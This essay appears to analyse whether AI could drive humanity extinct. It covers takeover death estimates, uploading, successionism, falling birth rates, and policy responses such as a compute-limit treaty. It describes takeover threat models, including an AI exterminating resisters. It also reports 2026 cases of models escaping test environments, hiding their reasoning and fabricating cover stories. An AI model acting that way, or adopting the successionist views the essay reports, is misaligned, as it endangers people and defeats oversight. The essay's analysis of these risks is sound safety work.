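John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the middle of the range. He expects either few deaths or something close to extinction, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately. They might defeat the AI before it became too strong. If they failed, it would have a reason to exterminate them. Levin sees few stable situations in which an AI has killed billions of people but lets the rest live.

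Levin compares humanity's defences to hospitals in a pandemic, which keep deaths low until they run out of beds and staff, after which deaths soar. Airliner accidents also tend toward extremes. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only some of the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh people's lives against distant galaxies. Today's AIs often misbehave when they are confused or have slipped into a malicious character, and a superintelligence in that state might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests.

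The airliner comparison is weak because passengers all hit the ground together, while people live all over the world. Disasters that spread often kill an intermediate share of the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans and then receded. Defeated populations also tend to surrender, and an AI strong enough to win might find it easy to guard the survivors. Levin's point about resistance is more persuasive for the period before the AIs have full control, when people can still do them serious damage. It suggests deaths during the takeover could be higher than Greenblatt expects.

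Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These estimates cover every future, including those in which no AI takes over, so his 29% is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%.

Levin estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number follows if the 29% and the 8% together make up all takeovers. Extinction or near-extinction then happens in 29 ÷ 37, or 78%, of takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the other 22%, that adds 11 points, for a total of 89%. The 78% is the figure to compare with Greenblatt's 25%, though it includes cases in which a few people survive.

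The calculation also assigns no probability to takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people. If such takeovers made up a fifth of Levin's 63%, expected deaths given a takeover would fall from 89% to about 67%, and the chance of extinction or near-extinction would fall from 78% to about 58%.

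## Might people choose to be replaced?

Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they agreed to become uploads. If everyone agreed, biological humans would die out without any AI having to decide whether to spare them. People might agree one at a time, each giving up a human body for better health, a sharper mind or a longer life. Humanity might also end because a small group with enough power accepted that outcome on everyone else's behalf, or because people had too few children.

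### Leaving the body

Moravec thought the human body was badly suited to thinking. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine interview, Platt quotes him as saying that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. His remedy was uploading. In one version, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain slice by slice and replaces each slice with a simulation of its neurons. By the time the skull is empty, the patient is running on a computer and has never lost consciousness.

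Moravec thought of a defence of this idea in high school. If somebody replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, no single replacement would seem to end your humanity, so when would it disappear? But parts that send the same signals would make you say the same things. You would report feeling fine even if your consciousness were fading, so nobody could tell from your answers whether the operation had preserved it.

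Uploading may also prove impossible. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map leaves out much of the chemistry. If uploading plainly failed, nobody would choose it, so it could not lead to extinction. But people might choose a kind of uploading that only seemed to work. If the upload of your grandmother told her old jokes and said she had never been happier, you might sign up too, even if the upload was not conscious.

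When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about people merging with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He had already said that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take one made of silicon if it let him live to 200.

People have taken only small steps so far. About a million people hear through cochlear implants. Mother Jones (2026) describes advertisements on the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby", part of a growing business in choosing between embryos. Neither threatens the species, because someone with an implant is still human and a chosen embryo grows into an ordinary child. Biological extinction would require everyone to give up their whole body, or parents to redesign their children so heavily that the children no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*.

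Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects competition to drive people to choose to be replaced. He compares human nature to a virus in an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put the virus's RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The virus no longer needed the protein coat it has to make in nature, so strands that had lost the instructions for the coat copied themselves faster. After 74 rounds, the strands had lost most of their original 4,500 units.

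Sotala argues that certain limits keep people human: minds are separate, people cannot rewrite their own desires, and nobody can make a thousand copies of a good worker. If technology removes these limits, people will be under pressure to shed whatever has become useless, because, he writes, "if you don't do it, then someone else will," and whoever does will outcompete those who keep it.

But Spiegelman's stripped-down RNA thrived only in dishes he kept supplying, and the original virus still infects bacteria. Stripped-down minds might likewise take over finance and engineering without removing people who make their living in other ways, as long as those people keep the land they live on.

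Competition might also push people to merge with AI for only a short time. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them.

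In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) doubts that merging would help for long. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If the same happens in other work, people who accept an implant will soon be no more employable than those who refuse one, because neither can compete with AI. Uploads might keep up for longer, but only by replacing themselves piece by piece, as in Bostrom's scenario.

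### Would the choice stay free?

Some people would say that extinction is not a catastrophe if everyone consents to it. If eight billion well-informed people each preferred life as an upload, and uploading really worked, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But getting genuine consent from everybody would be difficult.

Moravec told Platt that he only wanted to give people a choice. They could buy a cleaning robot or not, then upgrade to one that learned, then to one that claimed to be conscious, and finally to one clever enough to explain why they should not do what they wanted. He thought they would want every upgrade. But in his own forecast, the buyers choose only their household robots, not what happens next. Robot-run companies open factories in space, some go bankrupt, and their abandoned machines evolve without supervision until they want the Earth for themselves. Moravec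 did not think humanity would last long after that.

Other people's choices can also reduce the income of those who refuse. Suppose lawyers with implants can do ten times as much work in a day. An unaltered lawyer who used to earn $100,000 a year can now charge only $10,000 for the same work. No one has forced that lawyer to have an operation, but the lawyer still has to pay rent. This pressure would ease if AI later put both kinds of lawyer out of work, though by then the unaltered lawyer might have had the operation.

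Even people who do not need to compete may lose the things they rely on. When young people choose to leave a mountain village, the school closes, then the shop and the doctor's surgery, and the last residents move to town although they would rather have stayed. Similarly, if nine people in ten uploaded, nobody might make insulin or repair the water pipes for the rest. A machine economy could easily keep doing both, but somebody would have to instruct it to do so.

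Consent is harder to judge when people can edit their own desires. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less repellent than it did, so they adjust it again. They consent to every change, but by the last one their values are different from those they started with. Education and marriage change people's values too, so such a shift does not make the consent worthless. A waiting period, or a way to undo each change, would make the consent easier to trust.

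People can refuse a technology for generations if they have a way to live without it. The Amish reject much modern machinery, but they own farms, and American law exempts them from Social Security taxes and lets their children leave school after eighth grade. People who wanted to stay biological would need similar protection, including a right to food and land that did not depend on their earnings. Without that protection, the last people to upload might do so only to avoid starving.

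### People who would welcome a successor

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI or other successors to replace humanity. Moravec held an early version of this view. In *Mind Children*, he argued that people now pass on a vast stock of knowledge through books and computers as well as genes, and that intelligent machines will one day carry this culture forward without people. Humanity would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change". He did not think this was sad. He told Platt that robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more make it extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct.

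The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, uses the same comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Sutton likened controlling AI to having a button that turns off a misbehaving child. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But parents who are happy for their children to outlive them don't usually want to be killed by them.

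Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), gives a moral argument for replacing humans. People are wiping out other species and are cruel to one another. He thinks evolution built much of this cruelty into them, so education cannot cure it. The best human qualities, such as art, science and concern for others, could live on in machines without the worst ones. He concludes that people should build such machines "and then we should exit, stage left".

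Dietrich considers the objection that these machines would inherit a complete scientific worldview instead of struggling for it, and so would never feel the wonder that inspires art and discovery. He replies that consciousness, free will and the nature of morality would puzzle them as much as they puzzle people, and that this would be enough to make them wonder.

Dietrich's claim about education is easier to attack, because murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages while human genes have hardly changed. Machines might also share human vices, since today's AIs learn from human writing. Dietrich does not explain how billions of people who want to live could "exit" without somebody doing them terrible harm.

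Effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, appeal to physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out their principles. Jezos is the pen name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who describes the movement as having faith in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the universe does have such a tendency, that does not make it good or give anyone a duty to further it.

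Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Its organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have better experiences than any person. A researcher from a major AI company said he was content for humans not to survive, because AIs that had learned from human writing would preserve something of the human spirit.

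Faggella's argument gives people a reason to create happy AI minds, but hardly any reason to give up human ones. Christiano estimates that keeping the Earth livable would take only a tiny share of an expanding AI civilization's resources. A successionist who wanted to maximize happiness in the universe could therefore keep every living person while giving up very little of it. Vox adds that something can only be valuable to someone, and people are valuable to themselves.

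Wanting to leave biology is different from wanting AI to take over, but both can lead to the end of biological humanity. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to replace *Homo sapiens*, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

### How few successionists would it take?

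Critch thinks successionism would cause industrial dehumanization to continue until humans are extinct. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer supports human life, and to gain power from it until they die too.

Most people surely reject replacement, but the growing power of this minority partly answers that objection. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital successors to take over, and doubts that they would change their minds if they understood the idea better. But in a market, a minority can win without persuading anybody if its companies grow faster.

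Suppose successionists own 5% of industry. With a growth advantage of five percentage points a year, they would own half of it in:

ln(19) / 0.05 = 59 years

With an advantage of 20 points, it would take 15 years. But if they saved only the expense of reserving farmland, which by the earlier estimate might slow growth by 0.13 points, it would take nearly 2,300 years. So being willing to let people starve brings little commercial advantage. Giving up human control would bring a much bigger one, and plenty of people who hate the idea of extinction might do that too.

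Critch bases his numbers partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, are all right with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. That is one person's impression of an unusual profession. His definition covers only people who foresee extinction within their own lifetimes and accept it, but some of those colleagues may have been talking about the distant future, which is easier to be relaxed about than a threat to their own children.

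Still, a few people could have a large effect if they run AI companies. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that only a small number of people believe humanity should get out of AI's way, but that they hold "stations of great influence". In October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres, many readers took this to mean that AI should replace people. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader, though in computing a bootloader is a program that starts the main system and is no longer needed once that system is running.

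The attitude could spread without anyone becoming enthusiastic. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so ideas that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. He was accepting disempowerment rather than extinction, but someone who believes that nothing can be done is unlikely to oppose a successionist.

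### What would make a successor acceptable?

Alexander can imagine taking either side of this argument. In his optimistic story, AIs and people live together peacefully for a while, and some of them merge. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, make art that people could not understand, and remember humanity fondly. Biological humans stay on Earth or die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships". In his pessimistic story, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

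Alexander thinks a successor should be conscious, because a universe without experience might be worth nothing. He would be happier if it consisted of distinct individuals instead of one merged mind, and if it cared about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. Some science would survive in any case, since even an AI that only made paperclips would need physics, but music might not. He does not expect AIs to meet these conditions by default.

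The successor also should not take over by force. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may be smarter than people and just as conscious, but he suspects that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who once called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want to stop them. Defending people's rights to life, liberty and property is not prejudice.

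The alien fleet is an easy case because the aliens intend to kill. Alexander's test is harder to apply to a machine economy that buys up farmland at a fair price until the poor cannot afford food. The poor die even though nobody has attacked them or violated their property rights. To rule out that outcome, one has to read the right to life as including a right to the means of staying alive.

### Too few children

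A species can also die out without anyone dying early if its members stop reproducing. Spinney (2026) reports in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner party told his guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload themselves instead.

Birth rates were falling long before anyone could make such a promise. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, and a population needs about 2.1 to hold steady. The United Nations expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. South Korea's rate, one of the lowest in the world, fell to 0.72 in 2023 and recovered to about 0.8 in 2025. If the whole world stayed at a low rate forever, the time to extinction would be roughly:

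generations until one person is left = ln(8.2 billion) / ln(2.1 / children per woman)

At 0.8 children per woman, humanity would die out in 24 generations, or about 700 years. At the American rate of about 1.6, it would take 84 generations, or 2,500 years. A machine economy could transform the Earth many times over in that time, so low birth rates are unlikely to end humanity. They might matter sooner by giving countries short of workers another reason to automate.

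AI companions show little sign so far of reducing births. South Korea's fertility rate dropped below one child per woman in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, and it has risen since 2023 while chatbots have spread. Expensive housing, long working hours and later marriage are more likely causes of the low rate. This is weak evidence about the companions' eventual effect, though, because they are new and still improving. Entertainment can affect family size. The economist Eliana La Ferrara and two colleagues found that Brazilian women had fewer children once a network whose soap operas featured small families began broadcasting in their area. A patient, attractive robot partner might have a much larger effect. But robots that cooked, cleaned and got up at night for the baby could lead some couples to have another child.

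The main reason to doubt extinction by this route is that people differ. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that averages 3.2 children per woman, while everyone else averages 0.8. After five generations, or about 150 years, each group has roughly 65 million people. World population falls to a little under 130 million soon afterwards, then grows again. The Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, show that such communities can exist in a rich country.

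But the community would also shrink if more than about a third of its children left in each generation, and the outside world may become much more tempting than it is now. Communities that refuse uploading face the same problem. Some would probably keep enough children to last for centuries, as long as whoever controlled the machines left them their fields and did not ruin the climate.

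## Could people see the danger and stop it in time?

In 2024 Italy banned most new ground-mounted solar panels on farmland. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, panels spread over the world's fields until people starve, but the Italian government acted when panels covered well under 1% of the country's farmland and nobody had gone hungry because of them.

Optimists about premise 5 expect more of this. Starving or poisoning the whole world takes years, and people notice when food prices climb or children fall ill. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and those who object start with the votes, the courts, the armies and legal ownership of the machines. Governments already tax companies, limit pollution and decide what landowners may build, and they go much further in an emergency. By April 2020, a little over three months after China reported cases of a new lung disease, governments had told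 roughly half of humanity to stay at home. World output fell by about 3% that year. By the earlier estimate, reserving all the world's cropland for people would reduce output by only about 1.3%.

So the expense alone is unlikely to stop governments from keeping people alive. But people also have to recognise the danger while they can still act, and rival countries have to cooperate.

### Ozone and climate

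In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. Rich countries had ended almost all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had done the same by 2010, with money from a fund that the rich countries paid into. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

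The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so countries gained little by staying out. A few chemical companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

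Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds. These fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and a country that burns less of them pays for the change alone while everyone shares the benefit. The failure is only partial, since solar power became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s and forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from nearly 4°C to a little under 3°C.

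| | Ozone | Climate | Machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the cause? | A few chemical companies | Many producers of coal, oil and gas | A few makers of advanced chips and AI |
| Who relies on it? | A few industries | Nearly every industry | Potentially every industry |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, within years | Yes, after decades | Human workers, at a higher price |
| Can outsiders detect cheating? | Yes, in air samples | Mostly, from fuel records and satellites | Large data centres, but not software |
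| Do objectors keep their power? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

A machine economy would resemble the ozone problem in that few companies supply it, and the climate problem in that many depend on it. That favours acting early, through the chip makers, before every other industry has a reason to object. The last row of the table has no precedent in either case, since a machine economy would make the people who campaign against it less useful to their employers, which coal never did.

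### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether a person takes seriously its power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously bottlenecks like clinical trials. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others see the bottlenecks clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform those institutions and build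 up resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, which they think is the most neglected defence against AI risks. In a machine economy, resilience might mean food stocks, waterworks that people can run by hand, and farms that can operate without an AI company's permission.

In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that economic transformation will take decades, because businesses adopt inventions long after they are made. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, that weakens premises 2 and 3 as well as premise 5. History gives some support to their prediction of slow adoption, since American factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors.

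A bottleneck slows an industry only if every competitor has to go through it. The law makes all drug companies run trials, so none can get ahead by skipping them. But if an insurer's managers take a month to approve what its AI recommends, a new insurer can open without managers and get ahead. Institutions that bind everyone could therefore hold back a machine economy for a long time, but cautious firms probably could not.

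Even organisations with good reason to be careful sometimes adopt AI quickly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

### Noticing too late

People can lose control of what happens to them without any AI gaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly achieve and then reliably achieve them. This takes a continual loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and any part of that loop can fail.

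People may not see the danger in time because the warning signs lag behind it. In the simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise until automation is nearly complete, so the economic news could be good for most of the time that people could still change course. People may also fail to act because the danger sounds absurd. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also fear that early success in making AI do what people want would breed complacency, much as decades without nuclear war have done.

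Intervention may then come too late. The objectors may no longer have any labour to withhold, and switching off the machines could cut off their own food and water. Fast growth makes every delay more dangerous. The ozone response took 22 years from the first warning to the end of CFC production in rich countries. Over 22 years, an economy that grows by 3% a year nearly doubles. One that doubles every three years grows about 160-fold, and one that doubles every two years grows about 2,000-fold. If machines used 1% of the world's farmland at the first warning, and their need for land grew at either of the two faster rates, they would need all of it before a treaty that took 22 years came into full effect.

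Optimists can point to pensioners as evidence that people can keep political power after employers stop needing them. Most pensioners do no paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and many rich countries spend more on public pensions than on education. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the system to last, and human officials run the elections. An entirely retired population would have to rely much more on its votes alone.

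Laws that take effect automatically could shorten the delay. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and researchers had two hours to respond to an imagined AI crisis. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. Among other measures, the report recommends emergency spending that governments authorise in advance and that begins once job losses pass a threshold. A similar law could halt the conversion of farmland once a certain share had been converted. The organisers wrote the crisis into the scenario, so the games are weak evidence that one will happen, but they suggest that experienced people don't think governments are ready.

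### Industries that need living customers

Critch wants to give powerful businesses a financial reason to keep people alive. Hospitals already have one because they need patients, but chip factories don't. He wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. If these industries gain enough from AI over the next several years, they could lobby for laws that protect their customers, and healthier and better-informed people might keep up with the machines for longer. Critch has co-founded a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their health questions and help them prepare for appointments.

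Small industries often win political fights. Farms produce less than 1% of American output, but Congress often gives them more than $10 billion a year. Each farmer gains a lot from the payments and each taxpayer loses little, so farmers lobby harder.

Healthcare starts from a much stronger position, at about 18% of American output. But if it grew by 5% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 25%, its share would fall to about 0.7% after 20 years. That could still be enough for political influence where people voted, as the farmers show. It might not be enough if companies serving machines could outspend hospitals a hundred to one and politicians no longer needed voters.

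Patients must also be able to pay. If they lose their wages, hospitals will depend on government money and will lobby for more of it, which helps only if the government still listens. When asked how people could keep such influence without any economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't. He sees healthcare as a place where they still have some power.

Industries that serve people can also stop doing so. A farmer who can earn more from solar panels may stop growing food, and a hospital chain could sell its buildings to a data-centre company. Critch's plan would work better alongside laws that reserve some land and buildings for human use, so that the owners could make money from them only by serving people.

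### Taxing AI work

Taxes on AI could raise money for people who have lost their wages, or discourage companies from replacing workers. These aims can conflict. In the example of the two haulage firms, a fine of $2 million per handover kept people in charge by making automation unprofitable, but it would have raised no money because neither firm would have paid it.

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would mainly raise money. It would add a percentage to the price of AI services. To avoid discouraging investment in AI, they would apply it only to sales to final consumers. A haulage firm that bought an AI manager would pay no token tax, so the competitive trap would remain.

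To stop AI companies from under-reporting their sales, the cloud company that runs the model would independently check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. But a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has no seller or cloud provider to report it, and Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also worry that the countries with the leading AI companies could veto the tax.

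Falling prices can also reduce the revenue from a tax on AI services. If the price of a service falls 13-fold in a year and people buy ten times as much, a percentage tax raises 23% less. Governments could tax computing power instead, but Irwin and colleagues think that would be more likely to discourage innovation. That might be an advantage for someone trying to slow the growth of a machine economy.

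They designed their tax for the period when people are still the main consumers, since they think machines would replace people as consumers only in the most extreme forecasts. The extinction argument is about one of those forecasts. In an economy where machines mostly sold things to other machines, a tax on human shoppers would miss nearly all sales. The tax could still help before then if people used the money to buy land or shares that would support them later.

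### An agreement not to build superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a way to remove the competition itself. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Soares. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's safe AI.

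The plan limits the number of basic calculations that anyone may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition has to approve and monitor it.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

These are strict limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because they can't detect a training run by sampling the air. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip from Nvidia, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, they would take about two years to reach the illegal level of computation, but about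 a week to reach the level that requires approval. They would use about as much electricity as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so a small secret cluster would be hard to find.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a legal training run after five years could match one that now takes 243 times as many calculations. The plan therefore restricts some research too, and inspectors would interview scientists to check compliance. This is the hardest part to verify, because ideas have no size or power use for inspectors to detect. Restricting research resembles the relinquishment that Joy proposed, though the plan also covers chips, which inspectors can count. Stolen or hidden copies of existing models would be another gap, since a trained model fits on a few hard drives.

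Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries, with no way to enforce it elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They would use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt forbidden projects. That might work against a small country, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

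They also think China does not yet seem committed to racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for a deal. The mood in Washington is less encouraging, and they cite President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective the longer governments wait.

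An agreement that held would do a lot to block the side-effect route, because a machine economy that can run without people probably needs more capable AI than the agreement allows. Companies could still replace many workers with existing AI, but people would keep some bargaining power as long as they remained essential to some of the work.

### What warnings changed in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the AI company Anthropic committed, in the first version of its safety policy, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026)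 presented the new version as a way to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them.

The executive's reasoning resembles that of the haulage firms. The company may still care about the danger, since the prisoner's dilemma predicts the same behaviour even from people who care a great deal.

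That same winter, after a dispute over restrictions on military use, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. This gave rivals an opportunity to take Anthropic's business, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

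Warnings worked better when they concerned an immediate danger. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said its own most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By early September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

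The companies made real changes within weeks, without waiting for a disaster. But each change delayed or narrowed a product rather than ending it. The companies were also responding to specific incidents, but the slow loss of jobs and farmland may never produce one that forces anyone to act.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which cites more than two dozen sources. The sources said internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or even impossible to control, and that some had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for it. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Employees also told Mills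 they feared executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In an earlier case that supports this point, Anthropic had no plans in August to release a system it called Model 2 but was using it heavily inside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If companies keep their best models to themselves, AI research can continue at full speed while the public sees less of it. That would weaken the optimists' case, which depends on people being able to see what is coming.

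Public criticism had little visible effect on investors. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and racing to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company itself warns that such AI could escape human control. Its signatories hold views as different as those of Soares and the accelerationist Verdon. The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Investors who thought the warnings exaggerated had no reason to stay away, and neither did those who believed them but expected somebody else to buy the shares if they didn't.

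Governments can impose limits on all the companies at once, and some American politicians want them to act soon. After the November report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can already investigate companies and demand documents and testimony from them.

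A regulator with legal powers can achieve more than a voluntary pledge, and it can apply the same rules to every competitor. But the commission's consumer protection powers cover unfair and deceptive practices, so they would work much better against a company that hid a safety incident than against one that openly sold a cheap, reliable replacement for its customers' jobs.

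## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity run from well under 1% to 99.9%. Part of that range is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Some forecasts cover three years and others have no end date. Many combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and hardly any distinguish extinction as a side effect from deliberate killing.

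### Critch's 85%

Critch is one of the few people to give a separate probability for the gradual route. In his 2024 essay on AI and healthcare, he gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that led to extinction. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive that danger but gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. Together, these make an 85% chance of extinction, which he expects by about 2050.

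Critch can add the two figures because he defined them not to overlap. If an AI escapes control and the industry it builds then kills everyone, he counts that in the 35%. The 50% is a share of all futures, including those in which the first AGI has already doomed everyone. By his estimates, among the 65% of futures that avoid this, the gradual process kills everyone in 50 ÷ 65, or 77%.

These are personal judgements, not the output of a model, and Critch says he wants people to prove them wrong by acting. One reader of the essay objected that most people with power would oppose extinction and have years to see it coming. Critch's numbers imply that these people would fail to prevent it about three times in four. His 50% also includes some deaths from war, so it is not purely an estimate of side effects.

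### Surveys, tournaments and panels

In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

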